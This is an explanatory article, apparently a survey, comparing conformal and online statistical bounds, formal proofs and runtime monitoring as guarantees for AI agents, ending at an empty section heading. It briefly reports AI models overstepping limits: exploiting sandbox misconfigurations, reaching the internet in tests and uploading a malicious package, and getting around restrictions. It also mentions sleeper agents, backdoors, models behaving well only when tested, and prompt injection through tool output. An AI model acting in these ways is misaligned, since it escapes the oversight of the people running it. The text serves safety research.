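# Statistical guarantees for deployed AI systems: conformal prediction and online bounds compared with static proofs and runtime monitoring

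## What a guarantee about a deployed AI system claims

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim about how the system will behave in use, together with the reasons for believing it. Such claims matter more now that AI systems send messages, edit files and move money, often with nobody checking each step. The three main ways to justify trust in such a system are to prove properties of it before deployment, to monitor it while it runs, and to use statistics to bound how often it goes wrong.

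A static guarantee is a claim that engineers establish before deployment and do not update based on how the system then behaves. Its strongest form is a mathematical proof. Verification tools can prove, for example, that a small neural network for steering drones away from other aircraft gives an acceptable output for every input in a given range. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that proofs scale badly to large systems. They also often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an email gives away a trade secret, because such properties have no formula. Some researchers hope to get further by checking systems against a mathematical model of the world.

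Runtime monitoring means observing a system in use to raise an alarm or block an action. A gate is a component that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, comes with a gate in which a second AI model reviews risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this gate blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, while paid human testers facing the same commands caught 143. This is useful evidence, but no theorem guarantees a similar result on future commands. Monitoring is also limited because, as *Science of Safe AI* points out, there is usually no correct answer available to check a system against while it runs.

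The statistical approach starts with past cases that people have labelled right or wrong. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1998, uses those cases to set a threshold on the model's scores with a stated error rate. Related sequential methods keep adjusting as new labels come in. These methods are appealing because their theorems require no assumptions about the model's inner workings, though they do require assumptions about the data.

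### The four parts

A guarantee from any of the three approaches has four parts: the event it bounds, the strength of the bound, the period it covers and the assumptions behind it. "At most 5% of forbidden actions will get through, with 95% confidence, over the next quarter, provided those actions keep resembling the ones we audited" has all four. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) argues for a similar rule for scientific statistics in general, that a number supports a claim only if the claim, the way people gathered and analysed the data, and the method's formal guarantee are consistent with one another.

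The event is the part of a guarantee that is easiest to overlook. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a written policy into fixed rules for a gate and checks each rule before it goes live. The checks catch problems such as a rule that blocks the tool needed to satisfy it. In a simulated airline help desk, the share of state-changing calls (such as bookings and cancellations) that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a simulated shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The remaining violations do not contradict the checks, which established only that the rules could function and did not prove that they would stop every violation.

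### A gate that is "95% safe"

Consider an office assistant that proposes 10,000 actions a day. A screening model gives each proposal a suspicion score, a gate blocks the suspicious ones, and auditors later label some of the actions. Suppose 1% of proposals are violations, meaning actions that company policy forbids, and the gate misses 5% of those. Suppose too that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless proposals, the rate in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. An average day then looks like this:

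| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,860 | 40 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,865 | 135 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the gate lets through, which is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The release error rate is the share of released actions that are violations, which is 5 out of 9,865, or about 0.05%. The same five actions produce both rates, but the miss rate is about 100 times higher.

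Suppose a vendor calls this gate "95% safe". The phrase is ambiguous until the vendor says which event the 95% refers to. It could mean that the gate blocks 95% of violations, which is true. It could also mean that at least 95% of released actions are harmless, which is true but would be true without the gate, since 99% of the proposed actions were harmless. Or the 95% could be a confidence level, in which case the vendor has not yet given an error rate.

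If a better assistant proposes half as many violations, the release error rate halves, but the miss rate may not change. The two rates also require different evidence. Auditors who read 500 randomly chosen released actions a day can estimate the release error rate, but only slowly, because with five violations among 9,865 released actions, they will find none on about three days in four. To estimate the miss rate, they must also know how many violations the gate blocked.

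Researchers also switch between denominators. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical gate for AI agents that operate a phone. Its formula bounds the chance that a proposed action is both harmful and executed, but the paper explains a budget of 0.01 as keeping harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", which reads as a share of executed actions. The two rates can differ widely. If a gate executes 2,000 of 10,000 proposed actions and 100 of the executed actions are harmful, the error rate is 1% per proposal and 5% per executed action. For the office assistant, a 1% budget per proposal would again require no gate.

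Even a properly named miss rate depends on which violations were used in the test. Anthropic tested one version of its gate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The gate missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and 17% of the real cases. For the office assistant, those rates would mean about 6 and 17 released violations a day. With only 52 real cases, the 17% is a rough estimate, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. When Anthropic later reported a 7% miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks, it warned readers not to take that as the rate on real traffic.

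### Coverage, exchangeability and distribution shift

Much of the statistical literature uses coverage instead of miss rates. A conformal method typically returns a set of candidate answers, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. If the assistant sorts incoming mail and answers "legal or finance" for a letter that belongs to finance, the set contains the true answer. At 95% coverage, 5 letters in 100 belong to a department that is not in the set returned for them.

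Applying an error rate measured on old cases to new ones requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that all the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the method needs only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration and new cases does not depend on their order.

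Suppose the auditors shuffle one day's 9,865 released actions, five of which are violations, and read them all. The draws are not independent, because if the first is a violation, the chance that the next is one drops from 5 in 9,865 to 4 in 9,864. But they are exchangeable, because the violations are equally likely to be in any five positions. Independent draws are exchangeable only if they also have the same distribution. If each Monday action has a 1% chance of being a violation and each Friday action a 3% chance, the order matters, so the actions are not exchangeable even if none influences another.

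Exchangeability supports a claim about ranks. Suppose 99 past violations and one new one are ranked by suspicion score. If they are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new violation is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five least suspicious. A gate that blocks everything at or above the fifth-lowest of the 99 old scores will therefore miss it with probability 5%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) bases its proof of the general theorem on the same observation about ranks.

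This no longer holds under distribution shift, which is a change, after calibration or testing, in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. The inputs change if, for example, the assistant handles far more payments at the end of the month than it did during calibration. The relation to outcomes changes if the company forbids sharing customer lists with a contractor, so that a previously harmless action becomes a violation. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) mentions markets that move after new legislation and models deployed in new environments.

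### What a bad first week would prove

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) sort statistical methods for controlling AI outputs by four kinds of validity: fixed-horizon, marginal, long-run average and anytime. All four can come with the same 5% figure, but they differ in what they imply about a bad first week.

At a miss rate of 5%, the office gate should release about 35 of the week's 700 violations. Suppose it releases 70 and, generously, that auditors label everything, so the count is certain. If each violation independently had at most a 5% chance of slipping through, 70 or more would get through in fewer than one week in a million, so ordinary bad luck during the week does not explain the excess.

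A fixed-horizon guarantee with high probability is a bound that the company computes once, from a number of labelled cases fixed in advance, and that is correct with a stated probability. For the gate, the guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, the true miss rate is at most 5%. The bad week is strong evidence against this bound. Either the calibration sample was among the unlucky 5% that give a wrong bound, or an assumption has failed, perhaps because the violations changed or came in clusters. The company can't tell which from the week's count, but it should stop quoting 5% in either case.

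A fixed-horizon bound covers only one look at the data. If the company planned to test the live miss rate after 30 days but instead reruns the test every morning, the stated confidence no longer applies. Patra and Jha simulated a study with no real effect and 100 interim looks, each tested at the usual 5% level. In 37.6% of the runs, at least one look produced a false positive.

As *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains, the probability in a marginal guarantee is an average over the calibration set, the new input and the outcome together. The gate whose threshold was set from 99 old violations has this kind of guarantee. Its 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 that the company might have collected. If the cases are independent draws, about one company in forty will end up with a gate whose real miss rate is above 10%. That gate will tend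 to miss too many violations week after week, which is consistent with the theorem. All 700 violations went through one threshold from one calibration set, so they amount to little more than a single observation as a test of the theorem, and refuting it would take many deployments.

The average also covers different kinds of action. Suppose 90 of the day's 100 violations are emails and 10 are payments. A gate that catches every bad email and half the bad payments has a miss rate of exactly 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that call software tools, where an acceptable average can hide failures in rare, high-risk fields such as the recipient or the account number. A company can set separate thresholds for a few categories, but without further assumptions about the data, no method can use a finite calibration set to guarantee the error rate for every individual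 input.

A long-run average guarantee bounds the error frequency over a long stream without assuming a probability model. The method of Gibbs and Candès tightens the threshold after each error and relaxes it slightly after each success. They prove that after T rounds the error frequency differs from the target by at most (max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (γT), where a is the starting error level and γ is the step size. With a 5% target, a starting level of 5% and the step size from their experiments, 0.005, the bound is 191/T. If each labelled violation counts as one round, the first week has 700 rounds, and the bound allows a gap of 27 percentage points. The gate could therefore release up to 226 violations that week without breaking the guarantee, so releasing 70 is consistent with it. Releasing more than 226 would prove there was a programming error, since the inequality holds for every possible sequence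 of data. After a year, at 36,500 violations, the permitted gap is about half a percentage point.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) states that a correct long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. For example, a gate that repeatedly blocked everything for nineteen days and released everything on the twentieth would have a long-run miss rate of 5%.

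An anytime-valid guarantee holds, with a stated probability, at every time step of a data stream simultaneously. The standard form is a confidence sequence, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines as a series of ranges, one per time step, that all contain the true value with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. An ordinary confidence interval provides that probability at only one sample size. With a confidence sequence, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) points out, people can watch the results come in and stop when they like without invalidating the guarantee.

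Here the company may use the bad week as evidence as soon as it appears. With ten misses a day instead of five, a sequential test (one that tracks the evidence with an e-process) tuned to that doubling would need roughly 150 labelled violations, or a day and a half, to conclude that the miss rate is above 5%. The chance of a false alarm would stay below 5% over the whole life of the gate, however often anyone checked. If the company had instead held an anytime-valid certificate that the miss rate was at most 5%, the bad week would have the same two possible explanations as in the fixed-horizon case, a one-in-twenty accident or a failed assumption, but the company could have drawn that conclusion on any day it chose.

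Khosravi and Huo argue that some contracts need this form. Their example is a hospital whose contract caps flagged outputs at 5% of all released answers, evaluated continuously on that hospital's own stream. A cluster of early failures breaches the contract even if the average later falls below 5%. A marginal guarantee would not help, because it averages over a population of hospitals and the contract concerns only one. However, their theorem bounds the error rate by 5% plus a margin, which is widest in the first week and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of released answers.

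## The case for proving safety before deployment

One argument for proof is that every statistical bound relies on past cases, while an attacker will look for inputs unlike any of them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months evaluating it. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

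More testing does not help if a model can recognise test environments by their peculiar features, because it could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Even if it cannot, conditions change after testing. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles on similar roads. That estimate is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. They add that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once used to them, and the test result would then no longer apply.

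A proof covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody thought to test, so an attacker gains nothing by searching harder within that scope. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

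The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three components. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that its office assistant never sends customer records outside the company. The specification has to define "customer record" and "outside". The verifier also needs a world model to work out the consequences of the assistant's commands. For example, whether "send this file to the sales list" leaks anything depends on who is on the list and whether any of them forwards work email to a private account.

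Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, through models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of physics (level 4). At level 5 there is no world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds. The verifier has the longest scale:

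| Level | What the verifier does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests (1) or a standard set (2) | How the system behaves on those tests |
| 3–5 | Generates tests from random templates (3), from the system's responses (4) or from its internal states too (5) | How it behaves on many more tests |
| 6–7 | Searches so that it would eventually cover every input, with likely failures first at level 7 | Everything, but only after infinite time |
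| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far | How much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | Establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | That the true probability, according to the world model, is no higher |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and why |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. At level 7, a user who stops the verifier after a month cannot tell whether it has covered 99% of the possibilities or 1%. At level 8 the user knows how much it has covered, but leaving 1% of the possibilities unchecked does not mean a 1% chance of failure, because an attacker may target that 1%. Level 9 removes this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, even unreadable ones, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof and people need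 to understand only that program.

The scale has no entry for conformal prediction or confidence intervals. A 5% bound on the office gate's miss rate, with 95% confidence, resembles level 9 because it is an upper limit on a failure rate. But level 9 requires the limit to be correct, and this one may be wrong one time in twenty. It also applies only to the mix of violations in the sample, and an attacker can change that mix. Statistical bounds fall short of level 9 for these reasons, but unlike levels 6 and 7, they provide a number after a finite time.

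### How a proof about a neural network works

Consider a toy screening network with one input, the size of a payment *x* in thousands of dollars, and one output, a suspicion score *y*. Its two hidden units, *a* and *b*, replace negative values with zero:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 3.5 − x)

y = a + 2b

The gate blocks any payment that scores 2 or more, and the company wants proof that it blocks every payment from $2,000 to $4,000. A few tests are promising, with $2,000 scoring 4 and $3,000 and $4,000 each scoring 3. With a single input, the company could test every amount to the cent, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs, too many to test every combination.

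Interval arithmetic handles the whole range at once. If *x* lies between 2 and 4, then *a* lies between 1 and 3. 3.5 − *x* lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so *b* lies between 0 and 1.5. The score then lies between 1 + 0 = 1 and 3 + 3 = 6. Since 1 is below 2, this attempt proves nothing either way. The lower limit is too low because it combines the smallest *a*, which occurs at $2,000, with the smallest *b*, which occurs only from $3,500 upwards, and no single payment has both.

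Splitting the range fixes this. For payments from $2,000 to $3,000, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at least 0.5, so the score is at least 2. For payments from $3,000 to $4,000, *a* is at least 2 and *b* is at least 0, so the score is again at least 2. Together, these bounds prove the property for every payment in the range.

This splitting is called branch and bound. The best verifiers need fewer splits because they bound the values inside the network with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Here *b* is never less than 3.5 − x, so the score is never less than (x − 1) + 2(3.5 − x) = 6 − x. That is at least 2 for every *x* up to 4, which proves the property in one pass. If the gate blocked only scores of 3 or more, the property would be false, and a verifier could return a counterexample such as $3,500, which scores 2.5.

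### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses the straight-line method, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Difficulty depends on the size of the network, but also on its training and on the question:

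| Networks | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable turn advice across a range of flight situations | All 186 settled (139 proofs) |
| Predicted remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Stable and sensible predictions when sensor readings vary | All 62 settled (45 proofs) |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | The vehicle in the image is at the requested distance | 20 of 21 settled (8 proofs) |
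| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 settled (127 proofs) |
| Classifiers from a deliberately hard benchmark | Not given | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 38 of 60 settled (27 proofs) |

The organisers also set questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the largest network in the competition.

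The properties are narrow. One benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs also cover fewer cases than ordinary accuracy figures suggest. One classifier, trained for provable robustness, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the label correct and stable for only 66% under changes of up to 2 steps per pixel on a 255-step scale.

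SafeNLP is the benchmark closest to the office assistant. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them, and ask for a proof that the network puts every point in the box in the same class. They suggest using such networks to screen inputs to larger systems. However, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

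Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months.

### Verifying what surrounds the model

The office assistant needs a different kind of guarantee because its language model may have billions of parameters and some of the properties that matter have no formula. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the agent framework rather than the model. The framework is the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file. They argue that alignment training and monitoring a model's reasoning both depend on learned behaviour that nobody can verify. Sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviours that appear only in certain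 contexts, have survived standard safety training.

The proof treats the AI as an unspecified procedure that may return any action the interface allows. The verifier must then show that the framework stays within its policy whichever action it receives. The result therefore holds however capable or deceptive the model is, as long as the model can act only through that interface.

Moon and Varshney's proof by induction uses an abstract machine that obeys the policy and a concrete machine that mirrors the framework's main loop. The two machines start in matching states. Whenever their states match, any step the concrete machine takes, in response to any action, corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract machine, and their states still match afterwards. Therefore, no sequence of actions of any length can take the concrete machine outside the policy.

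This approach has been applied to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface that has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

A company could use the same method to prove that its assistant pays only approved accounts. A gate can enforce that rule without a proof, but a proof would also establish that no sequence of actions gets past the rule. The proof would not rule out the assistant emailing a trade secret to an approved address, because whether an email reveals a secret depends on what its text means. Moon and Varshney also warn against broad interfaces. If an approved tool can run any command, the proof guarantees little more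 than that the assistant used that tool.

A verified framework can still fail in deployment. The agent may affect the outside world by a route that the model of the interface omits, such as a bug in the operating system. The policy may also leave out something its authors wanted. Moon and Varshney found an example in their own work, in which AI models write specifications from a template. The template had no field for what one test agent did. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the safety property was true only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks and the final verification.

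### Bounding what the model writes

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verifies the model itself by bounding the probability that its response to one prompt satisfies a property. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and passes finished ones to a fixed test, such as a toxicity classifier. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.65 and the violations 0.15, the remaining 0.20 has not been checked, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.65 and 0.85. These bounds are certain, with no confidence level attached, and they hold whenever the user stops the search. For a single prompt, this is a level 9 guarantee.

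BEAVER works on models far larger than those in the competition. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, taking about two minutes per prompt. They called a prompt risky if the model had a more than 10% chance of producing a violation in response. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 toxicity prompts as risky, compared with 34 for a verifier that samples responses.

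That comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is. The rival verifier counts only the exact probability of each distinct response it has drawn, which is tiny for most long responses. The same computing budget is enough to draw at least 78 complete responses per prompt. On an average toxicity prompt, at least 76% of this model's responses are violations, so about 60 of the 78 would be toxic. An ordinary confidence interval would then show that the rate is far above 10%. In such cases, BEAVER adds certainty to a conclusion that statistics could already support.

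The certainty also applies only to the exact prompt, the chosen test and one setting for the model's randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length, so most of the assistant's emails are too long for the method. To draw conclusions about many prompts, the researchers combine BEAVER with statistics. They ran it on 300 prompts drawn at random from a large set of adversarial prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For all five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the set are risky.

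### Symbols and the world

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, not the world. A program and its specification are exact mathematical objects, so a proof can show that the program meets its specification. The harms that worry people most involve bodies, minds and institutions, for which nobody has exact rules or complete measurements. A proof that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything dangerous would need a model of how any sequence might affect a human being. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

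Software has a milder version of the problem. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols, and most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and networks. One of the three systems was IronFleet, whose proof style Moon and Varshney follow. Neural network proofs have a similar gap because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample can become valid or invalid depending on how the software runs the network.

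The advocates reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge them, as they do in other safety-critical industries. The model need not be precise either. Where human behaviour is unpredictable, it can include a range of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them, much as Moon and Varshney allow the AI to take any action. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if no model is good enough even then, presumably no other method could ensure safety.

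They also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in that model should be safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the office assistant's world model is wrong for one action in 10,000, the lower bound for a day of 10,000 actions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The proof can guarantee no more than a 37% chance of a day without harm. The assistant could still cause harm on fewer than 63% of days, since many modelling errors would be harmless. A 99% guarantee would require an ε of about one in a million for one day, or about one in 360 million for a year.

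The formula also assumes more than it appears to, because the limit ε has to hold at each step even given that the model has been right at every earlier step. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions a day and is wrong about exactly one, at a random position. Each action then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the wrong one, but the chance of a day without errors is zero, not the 37% given by the formula.

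Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. For one hour of the assistant's work, about 417 actions, the formula gives 96%. Over 24 such hours the figure is again 37%, so shorter periods help only if engineers correct the world model between them. Engineers also have to estimate ε from observations, using statistical checks on whether the world model still fits, because the proof does not provide it. The advocates accept much of this, and recommend monitoring the system as it runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over when the world model appears to be wrong.

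### What ARIA dropped and kept

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's outputs before they take effect.

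The programme has since changed direction. Its revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons, neither of which is that the proofs failed. AI has advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

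ARIA still funds the mathematical work, including languages for world models that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and specifications that limit the probability of harm. Energy grids and medical devices remain possible applications, but the first focus is cybersecurity, where the gap between a formal model and what it describes is narrowest because the thing to verify is itself a program. An earlier US military research programme showed that verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But proofs became too laborious as systems grew, and Ammann expects AI to change this.

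The new thesis also addresses part of the critics' case. It lists as unsolved the problem of how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system they actually have. As AI agents take over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

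## The case for monitoring without a formal guarantee

A monitor can work from a loose instruction, whereas a proof needs an exact definition of what the office assistant must not do. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested AI models as monitors by asking them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely an action was to violate a "safety, security, privacy, authorization, or financial-control policy". The prompt defined none of those terms.

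Monitoring also works on systems too large to verify, because a monitor needs only the system's inputs and outputs. The same classifier can check emails written by a small language model or a huge one.

Monitoring can also reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anyone writing rules for those tests would have had little reason to mention real websites. Anthropic found the incidents in stored records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that keeps its logs can search them for a kind of harm it has only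 just learned about, whereas a proof covers only the properties chosen when it was written.

### The main forms

| Form | What it examines | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One input, output or proposed action | Before the action, if it controls a gate |
| Rule checker | The history of actions, compared with a written rule | Before the action, if it controls a gate |
| Drift detector | The pattern of scores over many cases | After enough unusual cases have arrived |
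| Sampled human review | A selection of past actions | Hours or days later |

Developers already rely on such monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during tests of its models. It looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

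Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used the company's own sandbox software, which isolates a model from other systems, the monitors found no case of a model escaping to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had exploited, but none of these led to a compromise of an outside system.

Searches like this work only if the transcripts show what happened. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence in the four internet incidents, which made them easier to find than incidents involving deliberate deception would be.

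The share of cases that a monitor flags also differs from the share that are harmful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. For the office assistant, 0.01% would be one action a day. But if the monitors caught only one case in ten, the true rates could be ten times higher, so interpreting these figures requires knowing the monitors' miss rate.

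### Formal and informal monitors

A formal monitor, such as a check that a payment goes to an approved account, compares a record of the system's behaviour with a precisely stated rule. Its verdict on that rule is always right if the record is accurate and the software is correct. An informal monitor relies on the judgement of a person or a trained model, such as one that scores how suspicious an email is, and there is no known limit on how often it may be wrong.

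In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a formal monitor for the pedestrian detector of a simulated self-driving car. They wrote a rule in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how measurements may change over time, and software turned it into a monitor. The rule required the detector to keep reporting any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

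The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100 scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, so it did not apply. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. But checking that rule requires knowing which objects really are pedestrians, which is possible in a simulator but not in a car on the road. A person reviewing the footage could notice the mistake without any rule about statues, although nothing guarantees that they would.

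### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's main theorem concerns gates that must decide before an irreversible action, such as sending an email. To enforce a policy exactly, a gate must stop every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block an agent whose proposals all comply. The second requirement rules out a gate that blocks everything.

Ray proves that exact enforcement is possible if and only if the policy meets two conditions. First, every violation must include a finite history of actions that has already broken the policy, whatever happens next. Second, the gate must be able to recognise such histories, given correct answers to its queries about each action.

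If both conditions hold, the gate can track the history and block any action that would complete a violation. The first condition is necessary because, without it, an agent's actions could violate a policy without the violation showing up at any finite point. At each step, the actions so far could still be the beginning of a compliant sequence, so the gate must allow the next action or it would sometimes block a compliant agent. It therefore ends up allowing the entire violation. Ray shows that the gate cannot avoid this by making random choices or replacing one action with another.

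For example, the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the test. A confirmation could still arrive no matter how long a payment has gone unconfirmed, so no finite history proves a violation. The gate has to allow the payment in case the confirmation comes, and cannot take the money back if it never does. The company could instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce, but that is a different policy.

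Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies. One sets a daily limit on the total sent to any recipient, so the gate must keep a total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $10,000 and a supplier has already received $6,000 and $3,000 that day, the gate blocks a further $2,000 but would allow $1,000. The gate also needs a trusted clock because the totals restart each day.

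Another policy forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access. To enforce this, the gate needs to store only whether the user has revoked access. If so, it blocks every message.

The remaining policy forbids sending emails that contain personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The gate can easily look up the recipient, and if it could also correctly determine whether an email contains personal data, it could enforce the policy exactly without storing any history. But that depends on what the email means. A pattern search can find a phone number, but "the colleague from accounts who is having surgery on Friday" may identify someone without a name or number. The same phrase may be acceptable in one email and private information in another.

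The gate therefore has to rely on a fallible judge, usually a language model. The gate applies its rule perfectly but lets through every violation that the judge misses. The theorem is still valid, but it assumes that the judge's answers are correct, so its guarantee doesn't cover these violations.

Ray's experiments suggest that such judges vary widely. In one, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Given one of each at random, the best judge would rank the attacker's goal as riskier about 86% of the time, and the worst about 66%. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding context, so they might do better or worse in a real deployment.

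Another experiment tested whether judges' scores depend on who gave an instruction. Ray made 123 pairs in which both versions had the same proposed action and wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and in the other it came from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, while one with 7 billion gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116.

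A weak judge can reduce harm if the gate blocks enough. In 949 test runs of an AI agent, attacks succeeded 45 times without a gate and 4 times with one that used the 3-billion-parameter judge. However, that gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate using the larger judge blocked 12% of calls, but 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could easily be due to chance. Blocking can also change what the agent proposes next, so a judge's scores on recorded actions do not fully predict how the gate will perform.

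### Making sure the gate can block

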